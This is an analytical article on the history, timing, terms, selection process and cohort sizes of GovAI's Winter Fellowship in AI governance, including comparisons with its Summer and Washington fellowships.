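# The GovAI Winter Fellowship: origins, timing and differences from the Summer Fellowship

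## How GovAI's fellowship came to run twice a year, 2018 to early 2023

The GovAI Winter Fellowship is a three-month programme for people who want to work in AI governance, the study and practice of the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which runs the fellowship, is a nonprofit that does research, advises governments and companies, and trains newcomers to the field. The winter cohort runs from January to April, and a similar Summer Fellowship runs from June to August. The summer programme is older, and took its first fellows in 2019. GovAI was very probably running a winter cohort by early 2022, a year before it first published an account of what its winter fellows had done.

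GovAI began at the University of Oxford, but its own accounts of when it began differ by two years. In *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to a British government inquiry into computing power, Heim and Anderljung (2022) wrote that GovAI was founded in 2018 and first based at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), the director, Ben Garfinkel, traced the organisation's mission back to 2016. Both dates could be right if the research came before the formal organisation.

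At the end of 2019 GovAI was a small group, with seven core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators under its founder, the political scientist Allan Dafoe. That year its researchers published a survey of 2,000 Americans' attitudes to AI and wrote about export controls and technical standards. They also developed the "windfall clause", a proposal that AI developers should promise in advance to give away a substantial part of their profits if those profits ever reached an extreme share of the world economy. Fellows who came to Oxford in those years worked on similar questions.

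The fellow's job has changed little since. Under GovAI's current call for research fellows, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, each participant carries out a project of their own choice, attends a seminar series and question sessions with experts, and gets to know other people in the field. For summer 2023, GovAI offered an independent project in Oxford with a mentor from its research network and a stipend to cover accommodation, travel and living costs. It could also sponsor visas. It required no particular degree, but expected that the most promising candidates would typically have done graduate study or research in a related area.

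### The rounds of 2019 and 2020

GovAI launched the programme in 2019 as the GovAI Fellowship. More than 250 people applied, and five came to Oxford that summer as fellows. Five was a lot for GovAI to supervise, since it had only seven core researchers.

The idea of running the fellowship twice a year dates from the same time. In its report for 2019, GovAI announced that the programme would continue in 2020 with a spring cohort and a summer cohort. It gave no reason for wanting two, but it said in the same passage that it was still receiving many applications and expressions of interest from researchers around the world, which is consistent with wanting to accept more of them.

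It is unclear what happened to the spring cohort. A year later GovAI recorded only that it had run "another round" of the fellowship and welcomed seven fellows, with an acceptance rate of around 5%. The singular suggests one cohort, but seven people could also have come in two small groups, and GovAI did not give the months. The acceptance rate does not show which happened either. If it is based on the fellows who took up places, it implies about 140 applicants, well down on the year before, but a shorter or less widely advertised call could explain a drop of that size as easily as a cancelled one.

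It is unclear whether the spring 2020 cohort met or, if it did not, why. The COVID-19 pandemic is an obvious possible reason, since Britain's first lockdown began in March 2020, just when a spring cohort would have been arriving or settling in. But GovAI did not connect the two. Its report for 2020 mentions the pandemic only as a subject of research and debate, in a webinar on the economics of AI and a newspaper article on contact-tracing apps and privacy.

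For 2021, GovAI expected to open applications in the spring, and it no longer mentioned its plan for two cohorts. Its review of 2021 gives no figure for the number of fellows that year.

### Independence and new money

At the end of October 2021, GovAI left Oxford and relaunched as a nonprofit, with Dafoe as president and Garfinkel as acting director. Its new advisory board included Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, became GovAI's fiscal sponsor, providing legal and financial infrastructure until GovAI could set up its own.

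Leaving Oxford mattered for the fellowship because it freed GovAI to do things that a university department cannot easily do. In its review of 2021, published on 5 January 2022, GovAI described greater flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme development as one particularly significant result of the move. It planned to use that flexibility to explore more "field-building", the work of bringing people into a field and giving them ways to meet and publish. Its examples were an annual conference, research prizes, and help in bridging the gap between research and policy, but not a winter fellowship. This omission may not show that the fellowship was still to come, since GovAI would have had no reason to list something it had already begun among its ideas for the coming year.

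As it took on its new structure, GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 to fund its work over the following years. The donors it thanked included Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Open Philanthropy also recommended a two-year grant of $2,537,600, which GovAI intended to spend on research and on a "talent pipeline" for people interested in entering the field. Good Ventures' notice of the grant, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, gives no award date. But the money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, which became GovAI's sponsor only in 2021, so the grant very likely dates from GovAI's period of independence. It may be part of the $3.8 million, in which case it makes up two-thirds of the total, but neither GovAI nor the funder has confirmed this.

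A major funder had therefore agreed to pay for training newcomers, and not only as a by-product of research. A fellowship with stipends, travel and housing is one of the more direct ways to spend such money, but the notice doesn't name a programme or set aside money for a second cohort.

### The first winter cohort

The earliest sign of a winter programme is an old version of GovAI's opportunities page, which advertised "Our Summer and Winter Fellowships" with applications open. The page has a 2024 copyright line, but that comes from the website's common footer and doesn't date the text. Judging by its vacancies and other notices, the page dates from around January 2022. It listed openings for a Chief of Staff, which GovAI had announced on X on 24 November 2021, and for Research Fellows, announced there on 18 January 2022 with a deadline of 1 February. It also said that applications for a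 set of student research prizes would open in summer 2022. GovAI's review of 2021 mentions both searches.

The fellowship panel could still, in principle, be newer than the vacancies beside it. GovAI described its summer and winter programmes in almost the same words in November 2022 and May 2023, and it could have pasted that description into an older page without removing the expired vacancies.

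That is unlikely to matter, given Lennart Heim's career. Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, left GovAI for the research organisation RAND around the start of 2024. In its farewell, GovAI called him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training work. It wrote that he had joined on the Winter Fellowship Programme with limited experience, then became a Research Scholar (a one-year visiting post) and later a staff researcher. Heim signed his and Anderljung's submission to the British government, dated 5 August 2022, as a Research Scholar. His fellowship came before that, so a winter intake of some kind must have taken place by the winter of 2021–22.

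Heim's placement was probably that winter and not an earlier one. GovAI wrote that he had become a leading figure in the field "in the space of just two years", and two years before his departure is early 2022, a few months after the relaunch. The opportunities page used the phrase "Winter Fellowships" at about that time, which makes it less likely that GovAI in 2024 was applying its current label to a placement that originally had another name. The two pieces of evidence are independent, and together they make a winter cohort in early 2022 much more likely than not.

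The size of the winter group that Heim joined can only be guessed. GovAI reported 12 participants in its seasonal fellowships in 2022 but did not divide them between winter and summer. In the same report, it credited Emma Bluemke, who had managed its research for about two years before leaving, with building the fellowship up from "a four-person cohort with very little structure". That cohort does not match those of 2019, which had five fellows, or 2020, which had seven, and Bluemke's two years began roughly at the start of 2022. It may therefore have been Heim's winter group, which would leave eight fellows for the summer, but it could equally have been the unrecorded intake of 2021.

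GovAI published nothing at the time about what that winter's fellows worked on. This is weak evidence against the cohort's existence, since GovAI had not yet started writing up its cohorts. The earliest write-up in its list of posts is *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up*, dated 23 November 2022. It describes the summer and winter fellowships as two runs of one established programme and does not present the winter one as new.

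It is unknown when GovAI first invited applications for a winter cohort. Its opportunities page shows that a fellowship call was open around January 2022 but doesn't specify the season, and a cohort starting that month would already have been filled. The later call that closed on 15 January 2023, with decisions promised in April, covered only the summer 2023 cohort.

The record becomes firm with the early 2023 cohort. On 17 May 2023, GovAI published its *Winter Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up*, announcing that the fellowship had "recently ended" and presenting the fellows' projects. From then on, each GovAI winter cohort has a year in its name and its own public page, so 2023 can easily be mistaken for the winter programme's first year.

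By early 2023, the fellowship had become one of several GovAI training schemes. GovAI also hosted Research Scholars for a year at a time and, alongside the winter cohort, tried out an eight-week policy course for current and future policy practitioners in the United States. GovAI took 24 seasonal fellows in 2023, twice as many as in 2022.

### GovAI's reasons

GovAI's reasons for adding a winter cohort are not known. It gave no explanation in its review of 2021, on the opportunities page of early 2022, in the write-ups of the summer 2022 and winter 2023 cohorts, or in the report that describes Heim's arrival. In each of these, GovAI either doesn't mention the winter programme or refers to it as already established.

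The reasons GovAI gave for enlarging its training programmes in 2023 do not explain why it added a winter cohort. One was the fellowship's good results. Participants in its surveys had overwhelmingly found the fellowship valuable, above all for building expertise in their subject and making useful contacts. Former fellows had gone into government, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, into think tanks such as RAND and the AI Now Institute, and into the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI. GovAI also saw more vacancies in AI governance than ever before. Both are reasons to train more people, but a summer cohort of twice the size would have done that equally well. GovAI also gave these reasons when the winter cohort had very probably been running for a year or more.

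GovAI wanted two cohorts a year as early as 2019, when it was still part of the university and had taken on five fellows. The winter cohort seems to have appeared within months of the relaunch, when GovAI gained more freedom over its programmes and the money to use it. Those changes made a winter cohort possible, but GovAI itself never gave them as the reason for it.

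## The winter cohorts from 2023 to 2026

### Oxford in 2023 and 2024

The 2023 winter fellows spent their three months in Oxford and finished by mid-May. GovAI then described the fellowship as an opportunity for "early-career individuals". Some fellows extended work begun elsewhere, and others took up subjects new to them. It is unclear what GovAI paid them, but the terms were probably similar to those of that year's summer fellowship.

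It is hard to tell from GovAI's general publication lists how much of its research came from winter fellows. Its annual report for 2023 lists more than 60 research outputs from January 2023 to March 2024, but gives only authors and titles, without marking who had been a fellow. The wrap-ups are therefore the main record. Counting papers would also miss some of the work. *Winter Fellowship 2026*, GovAI's call for a later cohort, lists op-eds and blog posts alongside reports and journal articles as possible results of a project.

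The 2024 cohort also worked in Oxford. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* describes the programme as being for "up-and-coming individuals", which still suggests people near the start of their careers. The stipend and exact dates for that winter are unclear too.

One project from 2024 became *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a paper on what societies can do about dangerous AI capabilities once many people have access to them. Jamie Bernardi co-wrote it during his winter fellowship, according to his profile from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an AI policy think tank. His co-authors were Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung.

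The abstract appears in GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Many strategies for managing the risks of advanced AI focus on influencing which systems companies develop and how those systems spread. Bernardi and his co-authors argued that this approach becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it hampers beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. They proposed that society also adapt to the capabilities that spread anyway.

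Their framework covers measures that help society avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them, or remedy their effects. They applied it to election interference, cyberterrorism and failures to control AI systems. In an election, for example, a legislature might outlaw using AI to impersonate candidates, platforms might label fake recordings, and an electoral authority might prepare a way to correct the record before people vote. They also described a three-step cycle of adaptation and made recommendations to governments, industry and third parties.

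This is a conceptual argument with examples, and it does not show how well any particular measure would work. It is most convincing for harms that arrive as many small incidents, because people can learn from the early ones. A loss of control over an AI system might leave no time to learn, so the older strategy of limiting what developers build matters more in such cases. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to that strategy, not a replacement.

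GovAI chose the paper as one of six research highlights of 2024. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it also listed the paper's subject, "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to handle the negative impacts of AI, among the areas into which it wanted to expand in 2026. GovAI did not connect this plan with Bernardi's project.

Before becoming a fellow, Bernardi had co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity, and run its AI Safety Fundamentals course. After the Winter Fellowship he joined the first IAPS fellowship, a three-month programme with twelve participants that ended in October 2024. There he planned to continue with the subject of his winter project by looking for practical ways governments could help society adapt to advanced AI.

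### A wider group of applicants

By August 2024, GovAI was also inviting people who had already made a career in another field. Its call for winter 2025, which survives in a copy, NGOBOX's *Applications Invited for Winter Fellowship 2025*, addressed "early-career individuals or established professionals new to the field of AI governance". GovAI used nearly the same words in its *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*, its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* and its call for winter 2026.

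In the spring of 2024, GovAI was already considering a separate programme for mid- to late-career professionals who wanted to move into AI governance from neighbouring fields. More of them applied to the existing fellowships that year, as total applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700. It is unclear whether the new wording attracted them or GovAI changed the wording because they were already applying.

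GovAI broadened its call for applicants faster than it changed the fellowship's terms. For winter 2025, it still expected most strong candidates to come from graduate study or research, and it was particularly interested in people with strong technical backgrounds. In the next call, *Summer Fellowship 2025*, GovAI also counted relevant professional experience. It recognised that some of its conditions, such as full-time attendance in person, could be an obstacle for senior professionals and academics, and said it could sometimes make accommodations for exceptional candidates.

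For winter 2026 it kept both changes and no longer expressed a special interest in technical researchers. It asked for people from a range of professional backgrounds, including government, academia, industry and civil society.

### The 2025 cohort and the move to London

GovAI offered the 2025 winter fellows a £9,000 stipend plus support for travelling to Oxford. It has since reused that call's web address for its summer 2025 call, so the figure comes from copies on other websites. NGOBOX's copy and two more from early August 2024, Opportunities for Youth's *Winter Fellowship 2025* (2024) and Ogar's *Center for the Governance of AI Winter Fellowship 2025 (£9,000 stipend)* (2024), give the same amount and city. GovAI had not yet set exact dates and said only that the fellowship would run from January to April.

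The winter fellows of 2025 very probably worked in Oxford, as the call had promised. GovAI later wrote, in its annual report for 2025, that it had hosted two UK cohorts that year in its new London office, one from January and one from July. For the January cohort, this location is almost certainly wrong, or true only of its last days, because GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross, London, in April 2025, when the winter fellowship was ending. The same passage is imprecise about the summer cohort, which GovAI had advertised as starting on 9 June.

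The fellowship was one of the reasons for the move. Before moving, GovAI wrote that a larger London office would accommodate growing fellowship cohorts, and that it expected the city to benefit its training programmes. It also wanted access to a larger pool of talent, and to be closer to policymakers and other civil society organisations. Winter fellows would benefit from working in the same city as the people who make British AI policy and many of those who try to influence it.

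GovAI raised the stipend at the same time. The 2025 summer fellows, whose call for applications placed them in London from the start, received £11,000, compared with £9,000 for the winter fellows a few months earlier. GovAI gave no reason for the increase. Living in London usually costs more than living in Oxford, so the fellows were not necessarily better off.

### The first cohort in Washington, DC

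In 2025 GovAI also opened the fellowship in a second country, the United States. It thought the US would probably be one of the most influential countries in AI governance, but it had spent comparatively little time working with American policymakers in 2024. Its new programmes planned for 2025 included a Washington edition of the fellowship for people pursuing careers in US AI policy. In April 2025 it hired Martin Fukui to coordinate the programme.

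The launch call, GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, offered $18,000 and support for travel to Washington. The $18,000 was worth between £13,000 and £14,000 at mid-2025 exchange rates, more than GovAI paid in London. GovAI did not sponsor visas for Washington, so applicants already needed the right to work in the United States. GovAI addressed the call to "early- and mid-career professionals" and sought a broad set of political perspectives, which it did not ask for in its London calls. The research format was the same as in London.

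GovAI invited applications before it had decided on a season. It asked candidates whether they preferred 15 September to 5 December 2025 or 19 January to 10 April 2026. The two periods were equally long, and the second had the same dates as the London winter cohort.

GovAI chose to run its 2025 DC fellowship in the autumn, and published *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* after the cohort had finished. In its annual report, GovAI wrote that the fellowship had begun in October, some weeks later than advertised. It may have postponed the start, or it may have given the month imprecisely, as it did for that year's summer cohort in London.

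GovAI very probably had no Washington cohort in winter 2026. At the start of that year, when winter fellows would have been arriving, GovAI announced that it would host "another, larger fellowship" in Washington, "this time in summer 2026". It described its plans for the year in some detail but mentioned no winter cohort there. The two later Washington calls, GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* and *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, point applicants to the work of the "last DC cohort" and do not mention a winter 2026 cohort either.

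GovAI did not say why it preferred the autumn or what the candidates had answered. An autumn cohort would start four months sooner, and GovAI would not have to look after two new groups of fellows in the same week of January. But GovAI planned to run cohorts in London and Washington at the same time in summer 2026, so it cannot have objected to overlapping cohorts for long. Office space is another possible reason, because at the start of 2026 GovAI was still setting up a new Washington office for its fellows and researchers. The winter fellowship remained a British programme until GovAI advertised a Washington cohort for January 2027.

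### London in 2026

The 2026 cohort was the first winter cohort that GovAI recruited for London, and the first to receive the higher stipend of £11,000. GovAI scheduled it from 19 January to 10 April and added travel support, a desk and weekday lunches. Fellows spent the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a research proposal, which left about ten weeks for the research.

Michael Bennett, a fellow that winter, came from political philosophy. According to his GovAI staff profile, he had worked in that field for ten years, and his last post was a lectureship at Nottingham Trent University, where he studied how capitalism and democracy are related. During the fellowship, he studied the political consequences in the UK of AI disrupting the labour market.

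Bennett's project was close to both his earlier work and GovAI's. In 2025, GovAI researchers had helped estimate the share of work in American companies that large language models could affect. On average, the models could directly affect 17% of a workforce's tasks, or 47% if companies partly built them into the software their employees use. Bennett asked how such changes to jobs could affect a country's politics. His profile lists no publications, so his answer does not seem to be public yet.

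Calvin Duff, another winter fellow, had spent ten years in the British Foreign Office. According to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, he was posted to Hong Kong as vice consul, where he learned Cantonese and written Chinese to an advanced level and led reporting on national security trials. Before that, he built neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at a NASA research centre. At GovAI he studied how people on Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI.

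The question is useful for AI governance because Western writers often make claims about what China will do without knowing how Chinese readers receive their arguments. A study of online media can show which essays attract attention in China and how people interpret them. It is much weaker evidence of what Chinese officials think, since they may not share the views of people who write online, and censorship limits what anyone can publish.

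IAPS does not give the year of Duff's winter fellowship. It was probably 2026, since he joined IAPS as a senior fellow that year and GovAI was his most recent position.

Bennett and Duff are the kind of applicants GovAI began to invite in 2024, people with about ten years in another profession who were moving into AI governance. Two fellows are too few to show what the rest of the cohort was like, and GovAI does not appear to have published a wrap-up for winter 2026 by early December, almost eight months after the cohort ended. In 2023, it had published its winter wrap-up by mid-May.

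### Later careers

Bennett stayed at GovAI as a research manager on the team that runs its UK fellowships. Duff, like Bernardi two years earlier, went on to a fellowship at IAPS. GovAI's annual reports give fellows' career outcomes by year but do not separate the winter cohorts from the others.

According to GovAI, fellows from the 2024 cohorts went on to work in government, including at the US Department of Commerce, the EU AI Office and Britain's science and technology ministry. Others joined think tanks such as RAND or went into industry, including at Google DeepMind. Members of the 2025 cohorts moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, the Institute for Law and AI and Anthropic, among others. GovAI also wrote in *Summer Fellowship 2024* that some earlier fellows had gone on to build expertise at universities such as MIT and Stanford.

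According to GovAI, about 60% of its alumni had a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ended. Most of the others were in graduate education, in temporary roles or working in other fields, including technical AI safety. It is unclear how much the fellowship contributed to these outcomes. GovAI selects people who are already strongly considering a career in AI governance and rejects nearly all applicants, so many of those it accepts would probably have found work in the field anyway.

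In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, the average respondent estimated that the three-month fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. These figures rest on fellows' guesses about what would have happened without the programme, and people who enjoyed it may well overestimate its effect.

Comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed a place would be a better test. By early 2026, GovAI had built its first comprehensive database of what its alumni did next, which would supply the data on fellows. GovAI would still need to find out what happened to the applicants it rejected.

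## The 2027 Winter Fellowship compared with the summer programme

GovAI's next winter cohort starts in London on 18 January 2027, and its next summer cohort on 7 June. The two programmes are nearly the same apart from their dates, and the summer 2026 cohort already had most of the winter programme's current features.

| | Summer 2026 | Winter 2027 | Summer 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8 June to 28 August 2026 | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | 7 June to 27 August 2027 |
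| Deadline | 4 January 2026 | 12 July 2026 | 22 November 2026 |
| Days from deadline to start | 155 | 190 | 197 |
| Pay | £12,000 | £12,000 | Unclear |
| Tracks | Research and Applied | Research and Applied | Research and Applied |

### Dates, notice and pay

All three cohorts last twelve working weeks, or 82 days from the first Monday to the last Friday. GovAI confirms the summer 2027 dates on its opportunities page. The winter 2027 cohort may have slightly less working time because Easter falls on 28 March and brings two public holidays, while the summer cohort ends on the Friday before the August bank holiday.

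The winter 2027 application deadline, as GovAI gave it while the call was open, was 190 days before the start of the fellowship, compared with 155 days for summer 2026. But GovAI moved the following summer's deadline earlier, to November, which leaves 197 days, a week more than for winter.

For someone who has to resign from a job or apply for a visa, the date of GovAI's decision matters more than the application deadline. GovAI planned to tell winter 2027 candidates in October, 79 to 109 days before the start. For summer 2026, it planned to decide in March, 69 to 99 days before the start. Winter fellows therefore had about ten more days to prepare, which would rarely change anyone's plans.

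Two rounds a year also let unsuccessful candidates try again soon. A candidate whom GovAI turned down in October for the winter 2027 fellowship could still apply by 22 November for the following summer. With only a summer cohort, they might have to wait a year.

Pay does not depend on the season either, though increases have reached summer fellows first. GovAI paid £11,000 in winter 2026 and raised this to £12,000 for the *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Winter 2027 fellows will also receive £12,000. The previous increase also began with a summer cohort. This may be because GovAI reviews its terms once a year. The winter 2027 call describes the money as a salary and the summer 2026 call describes it as a stipend, but both use the heading "Salary", so the different wording may not mean much.

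### University calendars

GovAI has not said that it chose the winter dates to suit universities, but a second cohort could help people whose academic year leaves no room for a summer fellowship. Although term dates vary between universities and slightly from year to year, their usual pattern is enough to compare the two seasons.

An Oxford undergraduate who took the winter fellowship would miss a whole term. Oxford teaches in three eight-week terms, and the second usually runs from mid-January to mid-March. The first eight weeks of the fellowship would coincide with that term, and the last four would fall in the vacation. The summer fellowship overlaps with roughly the last two weeks of the third term, which could also be a serious problem because many students have exams then.

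The winter dates are even worse for students at American universities that teach in semesters. The spring semester usually runs from January to early May, so nearly all of the fellowship would clash with classes. The summer break, from May to late August, covers most or all of the summer fellowship. Some American universities use quarters instead and teach until about mid-June, so their students might have to miss the end of term to join a summer cohort.

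Australian universities have their long break from about late November to late February. A winter fellow from Australia could spend the first five or six weeks in London without missing any teaching, but would then miss about as many weeks of the new semester. The summer fellowship fits less well, because the Australian mid-year break lasts only about a month and the second semester starts in July or August. A cohort that ran from late November to mid-February would suit Australian students much better than either.

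A professor on leave could come in either season. Professors in Europe and North America often don't teach in summer, so a professor without leave would usually find the summer easier. The winter cohort helps most when a professor has leave in the spring semester and is busy with fieldwork or family in the summer.

Judging by academic calendars alone, summer suits most students at northern universities better, while winter suits Australian students slightly better. But many applicants are not tied to university terms. Doctoral students who have finished their coursework can often arrange a few months away, and someone who graduates in summer and starts another degree the following autumn is free in January. GovAI also recruits people from government, industry and civil society. The winter cohort probably widens access mainly by offering people who are not tied to terms a second start date.

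It is unknown whether the winter cohort has drawn fellows from different countries. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), published on 9 October, presents the projects and says the fellows came from various professional backgrounds and academic disciplines, but it does not say where they lived or studied before. It names Calvin Duff as a fellow, which confirms that his project on Chinese online media belonged to that cohort.

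### Visas, travel and attendance

GovAI's calls for the summer 2026 and winter 2027 fellowships in London both offer travel support and sponsorship for a three-month temporary work visa. Successful applicants who need a visa must stay for some time in the country where they apply for it, which could be difficult for someone already travelling or working abroad.

GovAI already offered this support for summer 2024, before the winter programme expanded. It accepted applications from anywhere in the world, sponsored visas and supported travel to Oxford. It also said that fellows could join outside the usual months in exceptional cases. If overseas applicants find the fellowship easier to reach than a similar unpaid placement, this is mainly because of the funding and visa sponsorship, which they would also have in summer.

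The main restriction is also the same in both seasons. GovAI expects London fellows to attend full time and in person, which excludes many people who cannot leave a job or family for three months. GovAI may make exceptions for senior candidates, but these do not cover early-career applicants with caring duties, who could still ask.

The terms differ much more between London and Washington. The DC Winter Fellowship 2027 has the same dates as the London cohort, and GovAI offers $21,000 and support for travel to Washington. But it still does not sponsor visas there, so the new winter cohort in Washington is of little use to most applicants from other countries.

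GovAI also applied this rule to the DC Summer Fellowship 2026, which offered the same pay. In both seasons, Washington is more flexible than London about part-time participation. Researchers at Washington think tanks, government staff and other local professionals whose work is relevant to AI governance may be able to join part-time for proportionately less pay. GovAI also explicitly welcomes applications from promising undergraduates to the Washington programme, though a fellowship from January to April would clash with the spring semester for most of them.

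### Projects and supervision

Research Track fellows do much the same in winter as in summer. Each has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network and two weeks to explore the field before settling on a proposal, only slightly more than the "first week or two" GovAI set aside for summer 2025. Besides the seminars and question sessions, GovAI runs workshops and meetings where fellows comment on each other's unfinished work.

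The same staff run both London cohorts, which helps explain why the two programmes are so similar. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 27 September 2026, requires the manager to be in London from January to April and from June to August. Each manager looks after 10 to 15 fellows per cohort and meets each one weekly. Supervisors are primarily responsible for feedback on fellows' work, while the manager helps fellows set goals, keep to their timetable and look for their next job.

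The Applied Track has changed more. It is for people who want to work in AI governance but not mainly as researchers, for example in communications, operations, fundraising or programme management. The summer 2025 call offered only research projects, but by summer 2026 GovAI was recruiting for both tracks. It is unclear whether the winter 2026 cohort had a separate Applied Track.

In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows were to carry out projects of their own choice. GovAI was open to many kinds of project if the applicant could explain how it would prepare them for a non-research career in the field. It listed applied projects that earlier fellows had done, such as organising an event, planning communications for a new AI safety organisation and writing policy memos, though those fellows may not have had a separate track.

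For winter 2027, GovAI or its partner organisations propose the projects. This practice also began in the summer programme, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. The summer 2026 projects included some from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank that works on extreme risks) and FAR.AI (an AI safety research organisation). GovAI seems either to have changed the arrangement after publishing the summer 2026 call or to have accepted partners' proposals alongside the fellows' own.

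A project from a partner gives the fellow a real client and perhaps a future employer. If the AI Security Institute needs someone to organise a series of events, for instance, a fellow can show over ten or twelve weeks that they can do it. But fellows have less freedom to try their own ideas. The winter 2027 Applied Track call does not mention a supervisor or a period of exploration, both of which the summer 2026 call promised. GovAI probably has not dropped them, since its September 2026 job advertisement still describes both as part of the fellowship in general.

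GovAI has kept partner projects for summer 2027, and its list of past contributors now includes Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. It also distinguishes more clearly between the tracks, advising people who want to do policy research or present research to policymakers to choose the Research Track, because GovAI's researchers do their own policy engagement.

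### Selection

Applicants for winter 2027 began with a written application. GovAI then asked some of them to take a 20-minute (approximate) automated test of abstract reasoning, and used it to help decide who would reach the second round. That round was a paid, remote work test in August. Interviews and reference checks followed in September.

The order was almost the same for summer 2026, with work tests in January and interviews in February. In that call, GovAI also listed an automated assessment of about 20 minutes but did not explain what it measured. For summer 2025, GovAI went straight from the written application to the work test. It therefore introduced the assessment between the two summer calls, and it is unclear whether applicants for winter 2026 took it.

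The Washington call for summer 2026 mentioned reference checks and an abstract reasoning assessment, so neither was new to GovAI when it recruited for winter 2027. The London call for the same summer did not mention reference checks.

GovAI has not explained why it added the automated test. The number of applicants is a likely reason, since staff cannot easily read thousands of applications closely or pay thousands of people to do a work test. A short reasoning test takes little effort to mark and can be marked the same way for everyone. However, it measures only some of the qualities GovAI says it wants, which include clear writing, relevant expertise, good judgement about projects and openness to feedback. A strong candidate who does badly on abstract puzzles could be rejected before anyone has seen their work test.

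### Cohort sizes and applicant numbers

GovAI has published yearly totals for its fellowships but has rarely given separate figures for winter and summer. For 2026, the projects in its wrap-ups show the minimum size of two of the cohorts.

| Year | Winter fellows | Summer fellows | All seasonal fellows | Applicants or applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | 12 | Unknown |
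| 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | More than 60 planned | Unknown |
| 2026 | At least 36 in London | At least 16 in Washington; London unknown | Around 100 places a year | Nearly 20,000 a year |

The 2024 total was one fewer than the 37 winter and summer fellows GovAI had expected that spring. For 2025, GovAI announced a target of more than 60 fellows, which would have been an increase of nearly 70%.

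GovAI's wrap-up for winter 2026 presents projects by 36 named fellows, as many as GovAI hosted in all of 2024. The cohort may have been larger, because some fellows may have been unable or unwilling to make their work public. GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, put each London cohort at about 45 people. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents projects by 16 fellows, and GovAI now describes its Washington cohorts as having about 20 members.

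The figure of around 100 places a year comes from the September 2026 advertisement for a manager of the London fellowships. GovAI does not say whether it refers to London alone. It could, since two London cohorts of 40 to 50 people would provide 80 to 100 places. But it would also fit the whole of 2026 if the London summer cohort had about 45 fellows, which would bring the total to 97 with the 36 and 16 in the wrap-ups.

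At these sizes, a second cohort makes better use of the same office and staff. To train 90 people in London in a single summer, GovAI would need about twice as many desks, research managers and supervisors for three months. Avoiding this may be part of why GovAI has kept the winter cohort, though it does not explain why GovAI started one when the whole year's intake was 12.

Admission became much more competitive between 2023 and 2024. GovAI accepted about 3.6% of applicants in 2023, assuming that year's fellows came from that year's applicants, and about 0.4% in 2024. Garfinkel wrote in early 2025 that applications had grown more than 100-fold in three years. If he was counting from 2021, his figure implies that fewer than 100 people applied that year, compared with more than 250 for the first cohort in 2019.

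Nearly 20,000 applications for around 100 places is an acceptance rate of about 0.5%, slightly higher than in 2024, as places have grown somewhat faster than applications. The comparison is rough because GovAI counted applicants in 2024 and applications in 2026, and one person can apply in both seasons. The figures also combine the two seasons, so they don't show whether a candidate has a better chance in winter or summer.
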